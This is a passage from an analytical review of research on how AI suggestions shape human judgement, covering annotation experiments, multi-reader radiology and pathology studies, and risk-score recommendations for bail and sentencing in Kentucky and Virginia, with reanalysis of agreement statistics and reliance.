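*Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (Schulz, Meyer and colleagues, 2019) reports how closely people agree when they correct the same automatic suggestions, and it includes a control group. The two experiments with parsers don't show this, because only one student corrected each version of the output. Experts in medicine or teaching read short texts in which students explained a diagnosis, and marked the passages where a student proposed a hypothesis, gathered evidence, evaluated it or drew a conclusion.

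Three of the five medical experts and two of the four teaching experts saw a model's suggestions and were told to accept only those they would have marked anyway. The others saw none. All the experts had labelled texts without suggestions for an earlier project, and agreement within each group was about the same then. The table gives a version of Krippendorff's alpha that also accounts for where each passage begins and ends, for two phases that used suggestions from the same model.

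| | Between raters, no suggestions | Between raters, suggestions | With the model, no suggestions | With the model, suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, first phase | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Medicine, later phase | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Teaching, first phase | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Teaching, later phase | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.54 |

The model influenced both groups of experts by about the same amount, but agreement between raters reflects this influence only in teaching. In the later medical phase, experts who saw suggestions agreed with the model much more than the control group did, but they agreed with one another exactly as much as the control group did. Someone who measured only agreement between raters would have concluded that the medical experts ignored the suggestions.

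In teaching, agreement between the experts rose more than random copying would produce. Their agreement with the AI model in the first phase implies a switching rate of about 17%. If each expert had copied on an independently chosen 17% of the text, the copying model predicts that agreement between them would have fallen from 0.73 to about 0.65. If they had copied on the same 17%, it would have risen to about 0.78, close to the 0.77 that Schulz and colleagues observed. This check is rough because alpha for passages is not quite the same as the correlation in the copying model, but it is plausible that both experts accepted the same convincing suggestions and rejected the same poor ones.

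The teaching result is still based on two pairs of people. In the last phase, after the suggestions had stopped, the pair that had seen them still scored higher, at 0.74 against 0.67, although it no longer agreed with the model more than the control pair did. The suggestions may therefore not have caused all of the earlier gap.

Schulz and colleagues also gave each expert suggestions from a personal model, trained on that expert's own earlier labels. Agreement between the teaching experts who had suggestions dropped from 0.80 to 0.72. The researchers attribute this to models that led the experts towards different labels, but agreement between the control pair dropped from 0.73 to 0.67 on the same texts, so most of the decline probably came from the texts.

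More reassuringly, when only one expert in a pair saw suggestions, the two generally agreed about as closely as two experts who both worked without them. If the suggestions had drawn people far from normal expert judgement, these pairs should have agreed less. Schulz and colleagues conclude that the bias was negligible, which seems fair for a model whose suggestions the experts rejected almost half the time.

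### Crowdworkers and a language model

People without expert knowledge accept far more AI advice than experts do. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 410 crowdworkers produced over 7,000 annotations. The main material was 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about the pandemic and vaccination. Raters could apply any of 20 labels to an excerpt, such as "Family & Friends" as a reason for a health decision. Five people labelled each excerpt in each condition, and nobody took part in more than one condition.

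A control group saw no suggestions. The other groups saw labels that GPT-4 had chosen, in one of three forms:

- a line of text under the excerpt that listed "Suggested tags"
- the same line with the words "Suggested tags from AI"
- highlighting on the suggested labels in the answer form itself

The researchers then calculated what share of GPT-4's suggested labels the raters had also applied.

| Raters who applied the label | No suggestions | With suggestions |
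|---|---|---|
| At least three of five | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least four of five | 24% | 56–65% |
| All five | 8% | 28–38% |

The highlighted labels had the highest share applied by all five raters, at 38%. Suggestions from another language model, Llama 3.1, had a somewhat weaker effect. At least three raters applied 65% of them.

These figures are strong evidence of reliance, since the groups differed only in what they saw. They are much weaker evidence of convergence, because they mix agreement with the AI and agreement between people. A label counts only if GPT-4 suggested it. If five raters all add a label that GPT-4 missed, the result does not change, and if all five reject a suggestion, this counts as a failure to agree even though they agree with each other.

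The table does not even show whether raters agreed with one another more about the suggested labels with suggestions than without. All ten pairs of raters agreed when none of the five applied a label, but the figures do not show how often this happened. Pairs could therefore have agreed on anywhere from 48% to 84% of the suggested labels without suggestions, and on about 62% to 80% with them. Agreement may have risen or fallen considerably.

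Krippendorff's alpha would have settled the question, but Schroeder and colleagues report it only for a preliminary exercise without AI, where it was low to medium, depending on the label. They state that giving several raters the same suggestions "inherently increases" such measures. A rise is likely when people accept most of the suggestions, but it isn't inevitable, especially on a task where the unaided majority did not apply 60% of the labels that the AI proposed.

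The suggestions changed the conclusions a researcher would draw from the labels. Unaided raters found four excerpts in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, while raters who saw GPT-4's list found 19, which moved data from the rarest internal motive to the joint second most common. Raters with suggestions did not work faster, although they also had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. They felt more confident and failed simple comprehension checks no more often than the control group.

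### Policy experts who never overlapped

Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) found a similar influence in *The LLM Effect* among four experts in international policy. The experts assigned topics to each paragraph of long interviews about AI policy in India, using a list of 20 topics they had agreed on beforehand. Each expert labelled one interview alone and another with GPT-4's labels on screen. Their average agreement with GPT-4, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 43.9% without its labels and 71.5% with them. One expert went from 29% to 84% and another only from 60% to 62%, though on different interviews.

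The researchers report an extremely small p-value for this difference, but they calculated it as if about 176 paragraphs were independent, when the paragraphs came from only four people. More importantly for the question of convergence, each of the four interviews had only one reader with the AI and one without. No two people labelled the same interview in the same condition, so the experiment cannot show whether the AI brought people's labels closer together.

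An earlier stage of the study allows a limited comparison. Two of the experts each drew up a list of topics with the help of 22 topics from GPT-4, and the other two worked without them. The assisted experts listed 14 and 12 topics and had six in common, out of 20 different topics between them. The unaided experts listed 14 and 21 and had eight in common, out of 27. The overlap was 30% in both pairs, even though the assisted experts had taken most of their topics from the AI.

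This looks like heavy reliance without convergence, but one pair in each condition is very little evidence. Each expert worked from an assigned interview, so the members of a pair were probably reading different material, which alone should have made their lists differ. An overlap of 30% was also harder to reach without the AI, because the unaided experts could invent any topic they liked, whereas two people who picked 14 and 12 topics at random from the AI's 22 would share seven or eight on average.

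### Inflated scores for the model

Researchers test a language model by measuring how well its answers agree with labels they treat as the truth. If people saw the model's answers while making those labels, their reliance on the model raises its score. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 scored 0.47 against unaided raters and 0.79 against raters who had seen its suggestions. These are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both missing and superfluous labels. Llama scored 0.44 and 0.79 in the same comparison. The models were the same in both cases, and a majority of five people had approved every label.

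The size of the effect depends on the switching rate. A model that matches 70% of people's unaided labels will appear right 85% of the time if people accept half of the labels they would otherwise have changed. The table gives the switching rates that the four studies imply, although these are only approximate for alpha, kappa and F1. The rate for Schulz and colleagues is from the later phase.

| Study | Agreement with the AI, unaided | Agreement with the AI, assisted | Implied switching rate | Agreement between raters who shared advice |
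|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berzak and colleagues, Turbo | 82.3% | 89.2% | 39% | Not measured |
| Schulz and colleagues, medicine | 0.55 | 0.69 | 31% | Same as control group |
| Schulz and colleagues, teaching | 0.40 | 0.54 | 23% | 0.07 above control group |
| Choi and colleagues | 0.44 | 0.72 | 49% | Not measurable |
| Schroeder and colleagues, GPT-4 | 0.47 | 0.79 | 60% | Not reported |

The last row describes the majority of five raters and the others describe individuals, so the rates are not strictly comparable.

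A higher score on assisted labels can be accurate, because people overlook things, particularly when they have 20 labels to consider, and a suggestion can remind them. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labelled speakers' characteristics in several languages, a language model correctly picked out examples that people had missed, such as an Italian remark that something did not look vegetarian. Some of the labels that GPT-4 added to the New York conversations may also have been right, but Schroeder and colleagues had no blind judges to check them.

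They could have learned more by scoring each model on the labels people made with the other's help, as Berzak and colleagues did with their parsers. Turbo gained 6.9 points on labels made from its own output but only 2.1 on labels made from RBG's. Some of the 2.1 points may reflect real improvements in the labels, given how evenly the judges divided when both parsers had proposed the same thing. The rest of the 6.9 points are much harder to justify because they went only to the parser whose output people had seen. Such a gain can also mislead someone choosing between two programs, since it made a parser that was no better than its rival appear about four points ahead.

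### More recent projects

Studies from 2025 and 2026 add some figures, but none is a large experiment that reports alpha for raters with and without the same suggestions. The closest is a small check in *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025). Two people labelled the emotions in 40 fragments of text while they could see a language model's labels. They agreed with each other and with the model between 70% and 80% of the time. When the researchers hid the model's labels, agreement fell only slightly and the work took about 50% longer, so they showed the labels again for another 160 fragments. With two people and 40 fragments, the check could easily have missed a moderate effect. The raters had also just worked through the model's labels and may have picked up its labelling patterns.

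People can agree with a language model as much as they agree with one another, even when the model has not influenced them. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* compared the two kinds of agreement across 14 labelling tasks. On the seven tasks where people agreed more, their average alpha was 0.61, and all but one of the language models had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. On the other seven, people had an alpha of 0.28 with one another and between 0.29 and 0.44 with the same models. Higher agreement with the AI than between raters therefore does not show that the raters relied on it.

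*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports a check in which three experts reviewed a sample of 25 records of AI agents at work, which a language model had also labelled. The experts agreed with the model on 95.7% of labels and with one another on 92.6%. The paper presents this as evidence that the model's labels are about as good as an expert's. But the two figures imply that when one expert departed from the model, a second expert made the same change at most about one time in seven. When the experts agreed with one another, they almost always agreed with the model too. They may have deferred to the model, or the model may have been nearly always right and the experts may have made occasional mistakes of their own.

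Some projects now arrange the work so that agreement between people is less likely to come from relying on the AI. *WhoSaidIt* reveals the model's labels only after people have recorded their own. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), a method for extracting information from historical documents, shows people two conflicting outputs from different models instead of one suggestion to accept or reject. This removes the single default, but people who all see the same two outputs may still overlook the same third answer.

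## Studies of doctors reading images with and without AI

Unlike the labelling experiments, medical studies often report both how closely doctors agree on the same cases with and without the same AI output and how often they are right. In some of these studies, a biopsy or later check-ups establish the correct answer, so accuracy doesn't depend on other people's opinions of the same image.

### Reading the same images twice

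In the usual design, each doctor reads every image twice. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues, 2025), seven radiologists looked for fractures in X-rays of children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a genetic condition that makes bones break easily. They first read the images without help. Eight weeks later, they read the same images again in a new order, this time with boxes that a commercial AI had drawn around suspected fractures.

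In these studies, the same doctors read the same images twice, first without AI and then, weeks later, with the AI's output on screen. Because the same people work under both conditions, differences in skill between two groups can't explain the result, and the study needs fewer specialists. The gap between rounds, known as a washout period, gives the doctors time to forget the images. They answer only once in the second round, after seeing the AI's output, so the record of their unaided judgement is weeks old.

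The main weakness is the order. Three other studies also had everyone work unaided first and with AI about a month later:

- Huo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning*, tested five doctors on hip X-rays of young children.
- Goh, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, tested 17 radiologists in Singapore.
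- Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Glandular Tissue Component Assessment on Breast Ultrasound*, had four radiologists grade the share of glandular tissue in the breast.

By the second round, raters have practised on the same images and software, and practice alone could make their readings more accurate and more alike. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the AI's contribution from the effects of order and repeated reading. Pauling and colleagues suggest adding radiologists who never use the AI, or who use it in the first round instead of the second.

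Having half the raters use the AI first and half use it second balances out the effects of practice. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025) did something close to this by randomizing the order for each of eight pathologists, who examined biopsies from the larynx. However, raters who start with the AI may learn from it and use what they learned in the unaided round, which is why Huo and colleagues kept a fixed order.

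Memory is a smaller problem for the study of convergence. A radiologist who remembers an earlier answer will probably repeat it, which makes the AI's influence look weaker than it is. People who remember nothing will still change some answers. Without advice or practice, they should move towards the AI's answer about as often as away from it, so only a difference between the two rates is a sign of influence.

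Most panels are also small. In *Inter- and Intraobserver Variability in Bowel Preparation Scoring for Colon Capsule Endoscopy* (Lei, Gaya and colleagues, 2025), nine people scored how clean the bowel was in videos from a swallowed camera, and eight of them returned for the round with AI. When the researchers left out one person at a time, the kappa for that round changed significantly in four of the eight cases.

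Two studies had no gap between unaided and aided readings. Dy, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *AI improves accuracy, agreement and efficiency of pathologists for Ki67 assessments*, mixed aided and unaided images in one online survey and rotated the aided ones to make them harder to recognise. Ponsiglione, Di Costanzo and colleagues (2026), in *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation*, used the sequential procedure, showing six radiologists the AI's output immediately after they had scored each scan. This gives readers little opportunity to improve through practice between readings.

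### Eight results side by side

Arrows point from results without AI to results with AI. Several of the figures for accuracy and for agreement with the AI were calculated from published counts.

| Study | Raters and cases | Agreement between raters | Agreement with the AI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dy and colleagues, Ki67 in breast cancer | 90 raters, 10 samples | Intraclass correlation 0.70 → 0.92; Fleiss's kappa 0.40 → 0.86 | Average score 5.4 → 0.5 points from the AI's | Mean error 5.9 → 2.1 points (AI alone 1.5) |
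| Huo and colleagues, children's hips | 5 raters, 82 X-rays | Fleiss's kappa 0.49 → 0.61 | Not reported | 79% → 85% (AI alone 88%) |
| Pauling and colleagues, osteogenesis imperfecta | 7 raters, 107 examinations | Mean Cohen's kappa 0.52 → 0.74 | Up by about 6 percentage points | 83% → 91% (AI alone 75%) |
| Ponsiglione and colleagues, prostate MRI | 6 raters, 100 patients | Fleiss's kappa 0.584 → 0.573 | Not reported | Area under the curve 0.86 → 0.87 |
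| Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues, larynx | 8 raters, 115 slides | Mean Cohen's kappa 0.62 → 0.74 | 68% with AI | 64% → 69% (AI alone 64%) |
| Goh and colleagues, mammography | 17 raters, 500 women | Cohen's kappa: junior residents 0.54 → 0.60, senior residents 0.59 → 0.62, consultants 0.66 → 0.71 | 81%, 81% and 84% with AI | 76% → 79%, 76% → 80%, 82% → 84% (AI alone 85%) |
| Jiang and colleagues, breast ultrasound | 4 raters, 150 images | Fleiss's kappa 0.36 → 0.59 | Not reported | 64% → 79% (AI alone 78%) |
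| Lei and colleagues, bowel videos | 9 raters, then 8; 25 videos | Intraclass correlation 0.90 → 0.69; Fleiss's kappa 0.27 → 0.27 | Not reported | No independent correct answer |

The area under the curve is the chance that a patient with cancer receives a higher score than a patient without it.

Agreement rose in six of the eight studies, and accuracy rose in the same six. People who are right more often must agree more often, unless their remaining errors become less alike. The effect of accuracy alone can be estimated from the rates at which Pauling and colleagues' radiologists recognised fractures and healthy bones. If the radiologists' errors were unrelated within each of these two groups of images, kappa would have been about 0.42 unaided and 0.65 with AI. The actual values were higher, 0.52 and 0.74, probably because everyone finds the same images hard. But the actual rise of 0.22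 was almost the same as the 0.23 expected from the gain in accuracy alone.

The same calculation for the hip X-rays gives a rise from 0.29 to 0.45, slightly more than the real rise from 0.49 to 0.61. Nearly all of the improvement there came from the junior radiologist and the two emergency physicians, while the two senior radiologists hardly changed. In both studies, people could have converged without sharing more errors than before, either because they followed an AI that was usually right or because they improved with practice.

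### Prostate scans: few changes, no convergence

In a study by Ponsiglione and colleagues, six radiologists scored each scan on PI-RADS, a five-point scale of how likely a patient is to have significant prostate cancer. Two were experts, two had moderate experience and two were residents. After seeing the AI's output, they changed 35 of their 600 scores, or about 6%. The residents made 19 of the changes, and one of the experts made none.

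The kappas alone would not prove that the radiologists ignored the AI, because in the copying model agreement can stay level while people copy a lot. The count of changed scores is much better evidence. Even if all 35 changes went towards the AI, it altered too few answers to have changed the group's agreement much. Agreement also fell slightly within each pair of equally experienced radiologists, for example from 0.86 to 0.84 between the residents.

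There was some sign of influence on a finer scale. The radiologists also rated the likelihood of significant cancer from 0 to 100, and the residents' ratings rose by about 9% after they saw the AI's output. The intraclass correlation for these ratings rose from 0.756 to 0.779. Ponsiglione and colleagues do not report how close the ratings were to the AI's, so this small increase could come from slight convergence on the AI's ratings or just from a second look.

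The changes the radiologists did make were not obviously improvements. They lowered a suspicious score 15 times, and in five of those cases the patient had significant cancer. They raised an unsuspicious score eight times, and the patient had significant cancer in only one of those cases. These numbers are very small, but there is no sign in them that the radiologists were picking out the AI's best advice.

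The readers in Ponsiglione and colleagues' study may have used the AI so little because they had just committed themselves to an answer, or because they worked at a specialist cancer centre and knew each patient's blood test results. Fogliato and colleagues' veterinary radiologists also rarely revised their findings after committing to them. Ponsiglione and colleagues cite an earlier study by Winkel and colleagues (2021) that used the same AI platform but left a gap between rounds. In that study, Fleiss's kappa for the more suspicious scores rose from 0.22 to 0.36. People may be more open to advice when they see it with a fresh image, although the gap also brings back the problem of practice.

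### Brittle bones: a common reference or a common source

The AI in the osteogenesis study was less accurate than the average radiologist, yet the radiologists did better when they used it. They had tended to report fractures that weren't there, and these false alarms fell from an average of 9.9 to 4.7 per radiologist across the 107 examinations.

Pauling and colleagues conclude that the AI "acts as a common reference for all radiologists" and makes diagnoses more consistent. The same result can be read less favorably, because seven radiologists consulted one source, which makes a second radiologist's agreement a weaker check on the first than it was without the AI. The value of the extra agreement depends largely on what happened when the AI was wrong.

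The study published enough detail to find out, at least for individual images. Each radiologist changed the answer for 50 of the 336 images on average:

| Average per radiologist | AI right (276 images) | AI wrong (60 images) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed to match the AI | 30.9 | 6.4 |
| Changed to differ from the AI | 6.7 | 6.0 |
| Net gain in right answers | +24.2 | −0.4 |

The whole gain came from images that the AI had judged correctly. Practice should also have helped on the images that the AI misjudged, so it probably does not explain most of the improvement, although those images may have been harder to learn from. On them, the radiologists moved towards the wrong answer about as often as they moved away from it. Sharing the same AI advice therefore seems to have made the radiologists more consistent without leading them, on balance, to adopt the AI's mistakes. Practice may still have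 improved some answers while the AI's advice made about as many others worse.

The results are less reassuring for individual fractures, of which an image can contain several. The AI missed 80 of the 206 fractures in the study. On average, each radiologist removed 35 marks in line with the AI's output, of which 19 were false alarms and 16 were real fractures. One X-ray showed three fractures in and around a boy's knee and thigh. The AI marked none of them, and some radiologists withdrew correct marks for two. The share of fractures that the average radiologist found fell from 80% to 77%, while kappa for individual fractures rose from 0.53 to 0.66. Some of that agreement must therefore come from radiologists missing the same fractures.

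The radiologists did not simply defer to the AI, however. They found an average of 159 fractures with its help, while the AI found 126 by itself, so they must have marked an average of at least 33 fractures that it missed.

Pauling and colleagues also looked for findings on which at least five of the seven radiologists disagreed with the AI. There were 86, and the radiologists were right in 76 of them. The AI had missed a fracture in 52 of the 76 and raised a false alarm in the other 24. The radiologists gave these answers in the first round, before they had seen any advice, so their agreement came from the X-rays and their training. The result shows that people can agree strongly with one another, and be right, when the AI's advice would have been different, but not that they can resist bad advice together once they have seen it.

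Those 86 findings would be the best place to look for reliance, because the AI opposed the majority on all of them. Pauling and colleagues do not report how the group answered them in the second round.

### Ki67: adopting the AI's number

The Ki67 study is the clearest case of pathologists converging on the AI's answer. Ki67 is a protein found in dividing cells, and pathologists estimate the percentage of tumour cells that contain it. In some breast cancers, a score of 20% or more can affect which drugs a patient receives. Dy and colleagues' AI marked every cell it counted and displayed the resulting percentage.

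The pathologists' average score for a sample differed from the AI's score by 5.4 percentage points when they worked without the AI and by 0.5 when they used it. They were told to count 500 cells, but the median time for an unaided sample was 7.5 seconds, so most of them must have judged by eye. An accurate count was therefore an obvious improvement on their own estimates.

In nine of the ten samples, the AI's score was within two points of the correct one, so following the AI and becoming more accurate look almost the same. They can be told apart in sample 10, where the correct score was 27.8% and the AI's was 33.9%. The pathologists' average moved from 19.6% to 32.3%, past the correct score and most of the way to the AI's. Reliance on the AI explains that overshoot, which better counting would not. The pathologists still ended up closer to the correct score than they had started, because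 their unaided estimates were further off than the AI's.

Sample 10 also shows that a group's scores can shift a lot without converging much. Their standard deviation fell only from 4.1 to 3.8 points, presumably because some people adopted the AI's number and others moved only part of the way towards it. Across all ten samples, the average standard deviation fell by about half, from 4.4 to 2.3.

The pathologists' answers changed even more on sample 7, although their level of agreement stayed almost the same. The correct score was 19.8%, just under the 20% threshold for treatment. Without the AI, 89% of the pathologists wrongly put it at 20% or above. With the AI, 87% correctly put it below 20%.

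Dy and colleagues see the higher agreement as a way to standardise Ki67 scoring. That seems reasonable for a counting task, much like several people using the same accurate thermometer. But when nearly everyone has adopted one number, an intraclass correlation of 0.92 is little evidence of how well any of them would have noticed that the number was wrong. The study also leaves out 26 of its 116 participants, who had each missed the correct score by more than 20 points at least once, although Dy and colleagues found similar trends with them included.

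Agreement rose even further in *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*. Kendall's tau-b, a measure of how similarly people rank cases, rose from 0.26 to 0.72, while the average time per image fell from 40 to 23 seconds. Because readers spent much less time on each image, closer inspection probably doesn't explain the increase in agreement. They may well have relied on the AI, but only their answers on images it got wrong could show whether they still checked its output.

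### Wrong advice about cancer

Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues' study provides better evidence that AI causes convergence, because the random order makes practice a less likely explanation. It also reports what happened when the AI made dangerous mistakes. The pathologists sorted slides into normal tissue, two grades of precancerous change and invasive cancer. The AI missed six of the 39 cancers, so the eight pathologists judged a cancer with wrong advice on screen 48 times. They recognised the cancer 29 times and missed it 19 times.

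In 14 of those 19 misses, the same pathologist had also missed the cancer without AI, yet the rough count of over-reliance described earlier would attribute many of the 19 to the AI. The pathologist had been right without AI in only the other five, and one or two of those answers might have changed on a second look anyway. The slides were difficult for everyone, with crushed tissue, awkward cuts or a cancer hidden under a normal surface, so people and the AI made many of the same errors without one influencing the other. Across all 39 cancers, misses fell from 54 to 35 with the AI's help.

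Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues report that the AI gave a low confidence score to each of its six mistakes, but that less experienced pathologists tended to follow its predictions anyway. They suggest a pop-up warning. On slides where the AI was confident, kappa rose from 0.73 without AI to 0.81 with it, while on the others it stayed at about 0.53. We would expect this pattern if people converged by following confident advice. However, the paper also uses "inter-rater agreement" for comparisons with the reference diagnosis, so these two kappas may not measure agreement between pathologists.

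It is also unclear whether the kappas in the Singapore mammography study measure agreement between radiologists or agreement between radiologists and the AI. Goh and colleagues print them under a heading about agreement with the AI, but their methods and discussion describe agreement between readers. Their counts of disagreements, which fit the published accuracy figures only for the round with AI, imply a kappa between consultants and the AI of about 0.67, while the paper gives 0.71. For senior and junior residents, the implied values are both 0.61, against 0.62 and 0.60 in the paper. The mismatch for consultants suggests that the kappas compare radiologists with one another, though the paper never states this explicitly. None of the three increases in kappa was statistically significant.

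The counts are more informative about reliance than the kappas. They imply that the AI missed 51 of the 250 cancers and raised false alarms for 23 of the 250 women without cancer. With its output on screen, the radiologists rejected the false alarms 87% of the time but found the missed cancers only 26% of the time. The low detection rate could reflect heavy reliance on the AI's negative results, but it could also reflect how hard the cancers were to detect. Unaided residents had missed more than 40% of all cancers, and the ones the AI missed were probably among the hardest. The radiologists' unaided answers for those 51 women would show how much the AI contributed. The radiologists were not following it blindly, since they also dismissed 26% of the cancers that it had correctly flagged.

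Some medical studies report kappa only for agreement with the correct answer. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection*, that kappa rose from 0.59 to 0.66 with AI for dental students, stayed at 0.71 for general dentists and fell from 0.75 to 0.73 for dental radiologists. The AI's kappa was 0.67. The three groups' kappas moved closer together, and two of them moved closer to the AI's. This may reflect the AI's influence, but it does not show whether people agreed with one another more.

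Jiang and colleagues' AI erred more systematically, placing 26 of the 36 breast images in the highest category too low. If the radiologists had copied it, they would have agreed on the wrong grade for most of these images. The paper does not give the radiologists' answers for these images, but across all 600 pairs of answers, the four radiologists changed from right to wrong only 21 times, so the AI can't have led them into more than 21 new errors. With the AI's help, the two senior radiologists were right on 133 and 131 images, while the AI was right on 117, so they must have correctly overruled it on at least 16 and 14 of its 33 mistakes.

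These figures depend on a reference that may be biased towards AI output. Two experts produced it by correcting outlines that another AI model had drawn, much as the students in Berzak and colleagues' study corrected a parser's output.

### When agreement falls

Lei and colleagues found that the intraclass correlation for bowel scores fell from 0.90 without AI to 0.69 with it, though they had expected AI to make the scores more consistent. Fleiss's kappa was 0.27 both with and without AI, but repeatedly resampling the data gave an estimate of 0.14 with AI. Scores also averaged about 1.5 points lower with AI, which could send more patients for an unnecessary colonoscopy.

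The decline was concentrated among less experienced people:

| | Intraclass correlation | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 0.90 → 0.87 | 0.29 → 0.41 |
| Less experienced | 0.88 → 0.56 | 0.24 → 0.15 |

Lei and colleagues suggest that experienced people mainly judged the images, while less experienced people relied more on the AI's timeline of cleanliness scores. If so, people gave the same advice very different weight, which can reduce agreement within a group. Two of the four less experienced people gave scores with AI that had almost no relation to their earlier scores.

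The study can't confirm this, because the AI and the amount of video people saw both changed between the rounds. In the first round, people watched the full video. In the second, they saw the timeline and the six dirtiest frames from each section of the bowel, and could look at only a few neighbouring frames. A patch of bowel hidden in one frame may be visible a moment later, so people who had to guess at the rest of the video might have disagreed more even without a score from the AI. A group that saw the selected frames without the timeline would have separated the two effects.

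## Evidence from courts and forecasting

A court normally gives each case to one judge, so researchers can't calculate kappa or count agreeing pairs as they can when several doctors read the same X-ray. Instead, they compare how often different judges make a given decision, such as releasing a defendant before trial.

The insurer would have the same problem if it sent each claim to only one reviewer. If it assigned claims at random, the reviewers' caseloads would be similar, and a lasting gap between their referral rates would come from the reviewers. Without random assignment, one reviewer may refer more claims because their town has more fraud, so a researcher would have to adjust for such differences.

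People's decision rates give less information about agreement than their answers to the same cases. Two reviewers who refer 30% and 50% of similar claims would disagree on at least 20% if they judged the same ones. But two reviewers who each refer 40% could agree on every claim or disagree on 80% of them. In the laboratory pilot on reoffending, advice raised agreement on some cases and lowered it on others, and a comparison of rates could miss both effects.

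Release rates also vary by chance. For a judge who releases half of all defendants, the standard error over 50 cases is about 7 percentage points, so two identical judges could easily appear 10 points apart. If a researcher has few cases from before judges had a tool and many from afterwards, judges may seem to converge only because their later rates are estimated more precisely.

The tools in the court studies below are points-based checklists. They are much simpler than current AI models, but the same question about shared advice applies to them.

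### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

Judges in Kentucky decide shortly after an arrest whether a defendant must pay to leave jail before trial. In 2011, officials scored each defendant from 0 to 24, using 12 yes-or-no questions about matters such as earlier convictions and missed court dates. Judges could learn whether the risk was low, moderate or high. That June, a new law added a recommendation not to require money from defendants with low or moderate risk, who made up 90% of cases.

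In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) compared these cases with high-risk cases, which had no recommendation, before and after the law. The share of defendants released without money bail rose by 15 percentage points from a baseline of 31%. By the formula for a switching rate, judges changed their decision in about 15 ÷ 69 = 22% of the cases where they would otherwise have required money.

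The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which may explain some of this rise. Albright estimates that judges had already been doing so in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, the recommendation made lenient bail 30% to 40% more common among defendants just below the high-risk threshold.

Lenient bail also rose by about 15 points for people arrested for minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges had little need of a score to see that these defendants were low-risk. Albright suggests that the recommendation reduced the blame judges would take if a released defendant committed a crime. If so, judges may have relied on the recommendation without learning anything from it.

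If every judge had switched at the same rate of 22%, their rates of release without money bail would have moved closer together. A judge who released 30% of defendants this way would have ended at about 45%, and one who released 50% would have ended at 61%, so the gap would have narrowed from 20 points to about 16.

Uneven use of advice can instead increase the differences between people's decisions. Suppose two judges each release 30% of defendants. After seeing the same recommendation, one switches to release in 40% of the remaining cases, while the other ignores it. Their release rates become 58% and 30%. Neither has moved away from the recommendation, but their rates now differ by 28 percentage points. Unequal weights on advice can similarly widen the spread of numerical estimates.

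Something similar seems to have happened in Kentucky. An earlier version of Albright (2024) found that, before the law took effect, Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores received lenient bail at similar rates. Afterwards, white defendants were about 10 percentage points more likely to receive it. The recommendation had raised the rate by 17.5 points for white defendants but only 9.4 points for Black defendants.

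Most of this difference arose because judges varied in how they responded to the recommendation, rather than because individual judges applied it differently to Black and white defendants. When Albright allowed for each judge's own response, the estimated difference shrank by three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant. In over half of Kentucky's counties, fewer than 5% of defendants are Black, but in a handful of others more than 30% are. Judges who saw more Black defendants tended to respond less to the recommendation. The reason is unclear, and the relationship was no longer statistically significant once Albright accounted for whether a county was rural.

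Megan Stevenson, who first studied the law in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), found a similar pattern. According to Albright, Stevenson found that judges with more white defendants became more lenient, and that differences in how courts responded explained the change in racial disparities.

Judges in the two kinds of county therefore appear to have diverged after receiving the same recommendation. If all judges had followed the recommendations, they would not have differed in low- and moderate-risk cases. The racial gap across all cases would have been 3.3 points instead of 9.3, and it would have remained because Black defendants had higher scores on average.

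This doesn't show that the spread across all judges grew, since judges within each kind of county may have become more alike. Albright estimated how much 114 of the 433 judges changed, not how far apart they were before and after. The data from before the law also cover less than three months, so imprecise early rates would be a problem for a simple comparison of the spread.

### Sentencing in Virginia

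In July 2002, Virginia's courts began using a risk score for people convicted of nonviolent felonies. For roughly the quarter with the lowest scores, a ticked box on the front of the sentencing worksheet recommended diversion, which meant probation or another alternative instead of jail, or a shorter jail sentence instead of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared defendants just below the cut-off with similar defendants just above it, who had no such recommendation.

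Judges diverted 44% of the defendants for whom the worksheet recommended diversion. Yet defendants just below the cut-off were only 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just above it. Judges would probably have diverted many of the 44% without the recommendation. Even the 6-point difference may not come entirely from recommending diversion, because judges seem to have treated the lack of a recommendation as a reason to be harsher. The overall incarceration rate for nonviolent offenders did not change.

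Judges' attitudes to the score varied widely. In a survey that Stevenson and Doleac cite, half of Virginia's judges always or almost always considered it, while 38% relied mainly on their own experience. One judge likened using it to going to psychics.

Stevenson and Doleac estimated the effect of the cut-off separately for each judge and then examined the half who appeared to respond most. Among these judges, sentences for Black defendants became about 17% longer relative to white defendants' sentences after the score was introduced. Racial disparities did not detectably change across the state as a whole. This again suggests that uneven use of one tool can make courts differ more in how they treat particular groups.

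The evidence is weaker than in Kentucky, though. Each judge's estimate depends on that judge's cases near the cut-off, so some judges probably fell in the responsive half by chance. Most sentences follow guilty pleas, which prosecutors often negotiate, so a court may seem responsive because its prosecutor pays attention to the score. The estimates measure how strongly each judge responded, not whether judges' sentences became more alike.

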